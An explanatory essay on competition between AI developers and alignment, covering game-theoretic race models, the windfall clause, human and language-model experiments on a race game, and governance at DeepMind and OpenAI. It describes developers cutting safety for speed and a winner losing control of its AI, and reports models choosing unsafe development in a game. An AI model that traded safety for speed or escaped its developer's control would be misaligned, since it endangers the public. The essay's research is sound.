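# Competition between AI developers, corporate incentives and the alignment of the first general AI

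## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would behave as it should. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Alignment researchers are trying to solve this problem, which they treat as largely technical.

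Another line of thought starts with who builds general AI. If the builder is a company with rivals, investors and a product to sell, an alignment method that works in the laboratory helps only if the company uses it, and uses it for a decent purpose. Researchers have built formal models of a race between developers since 2013, and in the second half of 2026 several developers tried to slow the actual race. The worry behind both efforts combines three claims that are usually presented as one argument, though some could be true and others false.

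### Three claims

Some people argue that competition would stop developers from aligning a powerful AI even if they knew how. Safety work takes time, and a rival that skips it may build the AI first. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Bengio and colleagues describe an everyday case, in which a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. A race here means a contest in which the advantage of finishing first is so large that each developer gives up some safety for speed. The contestants are the frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

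A different claim is that corporate incentives decide which organisation builds the first general AI and what that AI is made to pursue. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* attributes a version of this claim to OpenAI's founders. According to the letter, they set OpenAI up as a nonprofit because they believed that AGI would harm the public if a commercial entity with a profit motive controlled it.

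People often conclude from these two premises that an alignment method found in a university would not be enough. Someone can accept this and still think that academic alignment research is the most useful work available, since a world with no method is in worse trouble than one with an unused method.

The claim about competition and the claim about incentives are independent, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A company with no rivals would be under no pressure to hurry but could still build a general AI to maximise its profit. Two governments, or two charities, could cause a disaster by racing each other even if neither had a profit motive.

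### Alignment, and whose aims

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that people intend for it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose aims the system pursues. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals match its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment* when its goals fit those of society, including everyone the system affects.

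Two of their examples show the difference. Ted builds a filter for job applications and wants it free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The filter picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. Ted has a direct alignment problem because the system does something he did not want. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. Mark's system does exactly what he asked. The failure is social, and better engineering would not fix it.

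Korinek and Balwit also break direct alignment into three steps. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and have the system turn the goal into the right actions. Technical research mostly concerns the last two steps. When the operator is a company, its managers, board and investors have to work out what it wants.

### General AI, and who decides when it has arrived

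Sources set different standards for general AI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Bengio and colleagues require a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, and measures it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

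These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current generative systems are already AGI, because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family gave no answer without data on how far AI replaces workers. A single author did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems. A more durable observation is that whoever sets the definition controls when a company can announce that it has built AGI, which can move valuations and trigger regulation.

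The threshold for general AI can move, but the three claims do not need an exact one. They need a level of capability at which the prize is very large and a failure would be a catastrophe. Developers could reach that level before or after anyone agrees to call it general AI.

### The cost of alignment and the aims of a company

The *alignment tax* is what developers give up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, counts money, developers' time, computing power and lost performance. At one extreme the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, alignment makes the system useless, and the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. *Alignment Tax* describes the likely case as somewhere in between.

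The term "alignment tax" goes back at least to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), distinguishes a system that is trying to do what people want from one that is competent at it. Christiano expected the problem of intent to persist as competence improved. He saw two ways to deal with the tax. Developers and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers would accept it anyway.

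How much a developer will pay depends on its objective. A *company's objective* is what its decisions show it to be maximising, whether profit, growth, a stated mission or a mixture. The definition refers to decisions because a company's conduct can change while its charter stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey, borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the slow erosion of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal protection.

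Some writers call this objective the "corporate value function", which can cause confusion. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the *reward function* scores what happens and the *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given situation. A company's yearly profit is like a reward, and its estimate of all the profit that would follow from being first to market is like a value. The writers usually mean the reward, and O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* uses that word. The essay also argues that because companies pay executives and board members in stock options, the people who should restrain the company have the same incentive it does.

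### Where a solution can fail

Suppose some alignment method would make a safe first general AI possible. Things can still go wrong if nobody finds the method in time, if the builder does not use it, or if the builder uses it for a bad purpose.

Universities can do research to address the danger of finding the method too late. Competition matters even at this stage, because a faster race leaves less time for that research.

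Whether the builder then uses the method depends on the tax and on the pressure to avoid it. Academic researchers can make use more likely by reducing the time a method takes, since one that takes six months may go unused while one that takes a week goes into every model. Competition might even help. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2023, in *Want to win the AGI race*, that the ability to align an AGI could well be what limits its deployment. If customers and governments refuse systems they cannot trust, the developer with the best alignment wins the market, which repays its work on alignment. That holds only as far as buyers can tell an aligned system from one that merely seems aligned.

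A company that has completely solved direct alignment can still give its system a bad goal, and the better the method, the more reliably the system will pursue it. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* draws an analogy with social media companies, which make money from human attention while harming users' relationships and mental health. It argues that for-profit corporations do much of the leading AI work, and that an AI that faithfully served the same kind of objective would do the same kind of damage on a larger scale. The analogy gives a reason for concern, but it does not establish that every profitable use of general AI would be harmful, since many profitable products are not.

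### Two firms and one prize

A small example with invented numbers shows the precise form of the competition claim. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If a disaster happens, both get nothing.

If both are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 10%, so each expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 25%. The fast firm expects 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60 and the careful one 15. If both are fast, each again wins half the time, the chance of disaster is 40%, and each expects 30. In the right-hand half of the table, haste is more dangerous and everything else is the same.

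| Choices | Disaster, milder risk | Expected payoff | Disaster, severe risk | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10% | 45 each | 10% | 45 each |
| One fast | 25% | 60 fast, 15 careful | 50% | 40 fast, 10 careful |
| Both fast | 40% | 30 each | 70% | 15 each |

Under the milder risk, a firm with a careful rival gets 60 by being fast and 45 by being careful. With a fast rival, it gets 30 by being fast and 15 by being careful. Each firm does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both are fast and get 30, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Mutual haste is its only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms in this game already know how to be careful, but that knowledge does not change the outcome.

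One problem is that each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds, while everyone else bears the rest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the *hazard externality*. Gan measures the risk with a *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per month given that none has happened yet. A rate of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of disaster over a year.

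In the example, the first firm to speed up raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 25%. If the odds of winning stayed even, each firm would lose 7.5, including the one that sped up. But speeding up also shifts the odds toward the fast firm, which moves 22.5 to it from the careful firm. The fast firm therefore gains 15 and its rival loses 30. A disaster would also harm people with no stake in either firm, but the table doesn't include their losses.

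When the risk is severe, a firm with a careful rival gets 45 by being careful and 40 by being fast, so it does better to be careful. With a fast rival, it gets 10 by being careful and 15 by being fast, so it does better to be fast. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms are careful and one where both are fast. This is a *coordination game* of the type known as a stag hunt, and its difficulty is trust. With these numbers, a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful, and fast otherwise.

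The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by breaking a promise to be careful, so the promise won't hold unless somebody can punish a breach. In the coordination game, neither firm wants to break the promise as long as it believes the other will keep it, so inspection may be enough without penalties.

Small changes can also remove the problem. If, under the milder risk, speed raises the fast firm's odds only to 55%, that firm expects about 41 against a careful rival, less than the 45 it would expect by being careful too. A careful firm facing a fast one expects about 34, more than the 30 it would expect by being fast. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The same happens if each firm counts a disaster as a loss of more than 100 instead of as zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always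 reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the example, these would change the odds and the payoffs.

Much of the dispute about AI races is over which of these games the developers, or their governments, are playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) assumes the dilemma, in which a developer gains a decisive lead if it accelerates while its rivals hold back and becomes obsolete if it holds back while they accelerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that advocates of racing assume the same structure. It argues that the structure does not fit, because racing is not in a racer's own interest once it counts the dangers and the likelihood of provoking its opponent.

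The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the disagreement to a few quantities. In its model the winner takes from the loser, but with some probability the winner loses control of its AI and both sides suffer a catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when that probability is low and a stag hunt when it is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the post answers, had put it "well north of 50%". People who agree on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore disagree about which game is being played, because they value winning differently.

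Some models start from neither game. In a single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Both do better by playing unsafe, a structure called Deadlock. The social dilemma appears only over the whole race, where two players who are always safe expect 59 each and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Always playing unsafe therefore leaves both worse off once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms over time, facing a possible disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. In equilibrium, equally advanced firms can both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than current safety measures can handle, and race once it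 is far beyond them. Racing at full speed throughout can also be an equilibrium, even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance.

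## 2013 to 2020: the first models of a race to build AI

In October 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report with a formal model of how much safety a team would give up to build the first powerful AI before its rivals. The journal version came out in *AI and Society* in 2016, and several later models build on it.

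Every team in the model knows how to be completely safe, and the only open question is whether it chooses to be. The model also leaves out profit, so it separates the claim about competition from the claim about corporate incentives.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI, once built, works without a disaster. Safety also slows the team down, because its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1 that takes none and is certain to cause a disaster.

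A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds safe AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader, ahead by *D*, chooses a safety level *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting precautions until its own safety is just under *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff from winning. The follower therefore prefers to undercut the leader when *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* greater than *D*/*e*. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is *D*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. Armstrong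 and colleagues give the same formula and take it as the level the leader chooses.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.2 before the follower has a reason to overtake it, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower could win with safety just under 0.1, and it would prefer a nearly 10% chance of the prize to losing, which is worth nothing to it. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.4. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower, which is at least as much as it would gain by cutting its own safety to 0.2 to win.

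When capabilities are public, the more capable team always wins, so it is also the team that causes any disaster. The follower never builds the AI, but it increases the risk of disaster by being close enough to make the leader hurry.

These results depend on the assumption that safety slows a team down. The score subtracts one unit of speed for each unit of safety. If safety reduced speed by only half as much, a follower would have to cut its precautions by 0.4 to make up a lead of 0.2, and the leader could maintain twice as much safety as before. If safety did not reduce speed at all, every team would be fully safe however much it hated the others. Lowering the alignment tax, the speed lost to safety, therefore helps even in a bitter race. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks, and they advised steering research towards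 approaches where risk-taking gains little.

### More teams, and teams that know more

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, to calculate an overall chance of disaster. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, and cutting precautions seldom changes who wins. Differences in precautions determine the winner when μ is near zero, so no team takes any precautions.

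The result also depends on whether each team knows every team's capability, only its own, or not even its own. The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no capability is known | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
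| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every column, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When capabilities are public, adding teams increases the danger because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader in a larger field.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that cannot tell where it stands chooses a level of caution that suits the average race, while a team that knows it is almost level with a rival gives up nearly all caution. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or for all capabilities to be public can vary. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5,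 the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster in the first case and 67% in the second.

The finding would be a problem if it applied to real developers, because inspection and public testing are common proposals for making a race safer, and both would show rivals where they stand. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that led to a journal article in 2024, traced the finding to the original model's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. They added luck to a race between two teams, so that a small lead only somewhat improves a team's odds of winning.

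Information about rivals' capabilities then has two opposite effects, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. When small leads decide the race, the second effect is larger, and publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous, as in the original finding. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a team less, so the first effect is larger and publishing makes the race safer. The version with more luck seems closer to the real race, since progress in AI depends on computing power, new algorithms and a good deal of chance.

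Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This made the race more dangerous because losing teams tend to be the less capable ones, which take fewer safety precautions, and because each team has a reason to rely on the other's caution when overall safety depends on both. The change is hard to dispute, since a developer that comes second still owns a powerful system.

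### Why markets, courts and regulators may not be enough

Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, thought this was most likely because customers, courts and regulators make older industries pay for more of the harm they do. They argued that pressure from each of these is likely to be weaker in AI.

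Customers punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one. A buyer cannot check a complex AI model for safety, just as an airline passenger cannot check the aircraft's software. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that does not help if the first failure is a catastrophe. The developer may not know whether its model is safe either, and an overconfident company will unintentionally spend too little on safety. Many of the people harmed are not customers, such as the defendants when a court buys a biased tool for assessing them before trial.

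Liability law cannot make a company pay more than it has. Beyond that amount, further damage costs the company nothing extra, so the company has no financial reason to prevent it. Courts would also struggle to blame a single company for a diffuse harm such as falling trust in what people read online, and future generations cannot sue.

Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, a badly designed rule can increase the danger, and companies can avoid rules by moving to another country. Rules that respond to accidents may come too late if AI advances in sudden jumps, and a company that gained a huge lead from one jump would have little reason to care about customers or lawsuits. Askell and colleagues thought that safeguards imposed in advance, by the industry or an international body, would work better in that case.

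They were less sure that the race exists in the form the models assume. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development could also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line, in which companies still hurry when they are close together. Earlier work on such races found that they tend to end with one dominant company, which has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

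If the race had no finish line, companies would at least have time to learn whom they can trust. If a company cuts corners this year, its rivals can respond next year, and that threat makes cooperation easier than it would be in a race with only one round. Very fast progress would remove this advantage.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, meaning that companies keep to an agreed level of safety while competing on everything else. The conditions follow from one inequality. Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful. A careful company earns *a* if the rival is careful too and *b* if the rival is fast. A fast company earns *c* against a careful rival and *d* against a fast one. The company should be careful when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

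The severe-risk case of the invented example in the previous section shows how the conditions work. In that case *a* is 45, *b* is 10, *c* is 40 and *d* is 15, so a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. In the table, one payoff at a time changes by 4.

| Condition | Change in the example | Trust needed for care to pay |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: the rival will probably cooperate | *p* rises, payoffs stay the same | 50% |
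| Shared upside: mutual care pays well | *a* from 45 to 49 | 36% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs little | *b* from 10 to 14 | 17% |
| Low advantage: being fast alone gains little | *c* from 40 to 36 | 36% |
| Shared downside: mutual haste pays badly | *d* from 15 to 11 | 17% |

In this example, protecting a careful firm from a fast rival has a larger effect than rewarding it when the rival is also careful, but different payoffs could reverse that result.

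Trust alone cannot help under the milder risk, because each firm gains by being fast whatever the other does. A fine of 20 on any fast firm would help. Against a careful rival, a firm would then get 40 for being fast and 45 for being careful, and against a fast rival, 10 for being fast and 15 for being careful. Regulation of this kind reduces both the advantage of being the only fast firm and the appeal of both firms being fast.

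Companies can also try to police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. This may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. OpenAI made a different kind of commitment in its charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

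The three researchers acknowledged that their analysis covers only the pessimistic case. It assumes that the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, and it mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit. The researchers did not believe this about companies, and they warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

### Sharing the prize

Enmity in the race model depends partly on who gets the money. If the loser received a share of the winner's gains, it would mind losing less and have less reason to cut corners. The *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have this effect. Under the clause, an AI developer promises in advance to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*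 (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to the Oxford race model to see how it would affect safety.

Suppose each firm pledges to donate a share *t* of the prize to good causes. A firm values a donated pound at 1 − *w* of a pound it keeps, so *w* measures how far the good causes are from what the firm wants. A safe AI is then worth 1 − *tw* to the winner. It is worth (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *w*) to the loser, where the first term comes from the part the winner keeps and the second from the part it donates. The firms therefore behave as if their enmity *e* had been multiplied by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

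In an example with two firms, enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *w* is 0.2. Without a pledge, a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2. If both firms pledge half the prize, a safe AI is worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.4 to the loser. Effective enmity falls to 0.56, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.36. If they pledge five-sixths of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe.

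The leader gives away most of the prize but still gains, because without the pledge it faced an 80% chance of a disaster and no prize. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83, and the follower's rises from 0 to 0.67. This is why Bova and colleagues found that firms have the most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous. They also found that firms seldom want to back out after learning who is ahead. In their version, the pledge binds only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one to give its profits away.

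The arithmetic holds only if the firms agree about the danger and care about the good causes. A leader that believes its AI is safe without extra precautions would see the pledge as a large donation with no benefit. If the firms regard donated money as wasted, *w* is 1 and the pledge has no effect on safety, whatever its size.

The prize also has to be divisible. Profits can be divided, but a company that controlled the first general AI might gain market dominance or political power, which is harder to donate. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that the company might even gain enough power to disrupt any legal attempt to hold it to the promise.

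### Races with many rounds

The Oxford model reduces the race to a single choice. Real developers sell products along the way, watch each other and change course. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with these features. Two developers compete over many rounds, share a market in each round in proportion to their speed, and try to win a large prize at the end. A safe developer pays a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The risk of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe. Each unsafe round also carries a chance of exposure, in which case the developer earns nothing from that round's sales.

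Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. The researchers use *evolutionary game theory* to calculate which strategies become common in a large simulated population whose members tend to copy those who earn more. The model does not assume that anyone works out the best strategy.

When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Suppose two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but each keeps its gains only if it avoids a setback. The unsafe pair does better when 1.5 times the chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1, which means the risk of a setback is below 33%.

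Which behaviour spreads through the population depends instead on how much each kind of developer gets against its rivals. If the full prize, earned at normal speed, counts as 1, a safe developer gets 0.5 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 1.5 against a safe rival and 0.75 against an unsafe one, both multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, a safe developer gets more on average only when the risk of a setback is above 78%.

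Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, they choose speed and are better off for it, so enforcing safety makes them worse off. With more than two developers, the middle range expands and the top one disappears, because a single unsafe competitor can win the race.

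In a very long race the final prize hardly matters, and developers may act safely even when they would both do better by being unsafe. In one of the paper's settings, the market is worth 4 a round, safety costs 1, and an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being exposed. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 1.5 each before setbacks, so both would do better by being unsafe if the risk of a setback is below a third. Safe behaviour spreads anyway because an exposed developer loses the whole market to a safe rival. Han and colleagues conclude that heavy monitoring holds back useful innovation in such cases.

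That conclusion should not be applied to catastrophic risks, because "social welfare" in the model means the average payoff of the developers. A setback hurts only the developer that cut corners or, in an extended version, its competitors as well, but nobody outside the race. Two companies might accept a 30% risk of losing their investment in exchange for speed, but the public would hardly accept a 30% risk of catastrophe for the same reason. Counting the public's losses would lower the level of risk at which regulation starts to help.

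The researchers also note that they treat AGI as the prize in one race, although it would probably require solutions to several problems that developers reach at different times.

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), placed developers in networks. Arranging them on a grid, each with the same number of competitors, made almost no difference. In networks where a few developers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe behaviour fell under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected companies. Their suggestion may apply better to the AI industry as a whole than to its frontier, where the few leading developers all compete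 with one another.

### People and language models in the same race

The models predict what players would do if they calculated their choices or copied others. Seven years later, researchers had people play a version of the race that Han and colleagues had designed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited participants online in pairs, and each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last.

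Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. A player who was unsafe against a safe opponent earned 2.4 in that round, and the opponent earned 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end received 100, or half that in a tie. Only winners then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

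The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90% group played no more safely than people in the 60% group. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

In a further analysis of the data, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. For a player who had been safe in the previous round and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. This fits the strategy of conditional safety in the earlier models.

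The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with a larger lead. Earlier experiments with contests found that people gamble more when they are likely to lose, so the effect is plausible, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

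The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. Measurements of how much risk competition adds came only with the economic models of 2026. All the risk was private, so a reckless player could not hurt anyone else. With a maximum risk of 10%, the best strategy was to be unsafe throughout.

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. People had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and the three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

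Players differed in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Human players varied much more. The researchers grouped similar records of play into eleven common patterns, though about 13% of the records fitted none of them. Human records appeared in all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest share of records outside every pattern, at 52%.

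The wording of the instructions could outweigh all of this. In the models tested for it, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The rates therefore show how a model played under one set of instructions and are weak evidence of how safe it is in general.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. None of the seven models in the main comparison took the comprehension test. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, took it and correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs.

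Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither rate rose steadily. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these races cannot isolate the effect of an extra competitor or properly test the Oxford prediction that more teams mean more danger.

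## 2014 to 2026: companies set up to resist commercial pressure

The race models treat a developer's aims as fixed, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' aims could change. Each group expected investors or a parent company to push for speed and profit one day, and each tried to put binding limits on its company in advance.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Investors who want more profit therefore have a lawful way to press for it. The founders tried to prevent this with a contract, a charity or a trust. Whether such an arrangement works depends on who can enforce it and whether they are willing to accept the losses that enforcement would bring.

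### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put the ethics board in control of any general AI that DeepMind built.

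This was a large concession on paper, but Google never named the board's members, and outsiders could not check the terms. Google also owned DeepMind outright, so to enforce the agreement, DeepMind's managers would have had to challenge the company that paid their salaries and computing bills.

DeepMind evidently wanted a firmer safeguard than its original ethics board, because it spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One of its proposals was a legal form used by non-profit groups, on the grounds that no single company should control powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt.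 In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. There is no publicly known case of the original ethics board overruling Google.

### OpenAI's charity and its company

OpenAI's founders chose a stronger legal structure in 2015 by setting it up as a non-profit, which has no shareholders. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and a state attorney general could take them to court if they abandoned the organization's charitable purpose.

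OpenAI's 2018 charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the Oxford race model, a leader that could trust the runner-up to help could work more slowly.

But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safe and well-intentioned enough to qualify, and competing companies seldom judge each other that favorably. No outsider can enforce the promise, and keeping it would mean giving up the business when it was most valuable. OpenAI has never publicly applied the promise to a competitor.

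A charity cannot sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit board's control and capped its investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in ($1 billion on a $10 million investment), and the non-profit would get anything beyond that.

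The cap reduced the prize for winning, as the windfall clause would, but only at a level of success that hardly any company has reached. Below the cap, an investor in OpenAI had the same financial incentive as an investor in any other company.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

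No investor had a vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, the largest, had put in about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the employees' letter. The board still had full legal control of the company, but the company would soon have lost nearly all its staff if they had carried out their threat.

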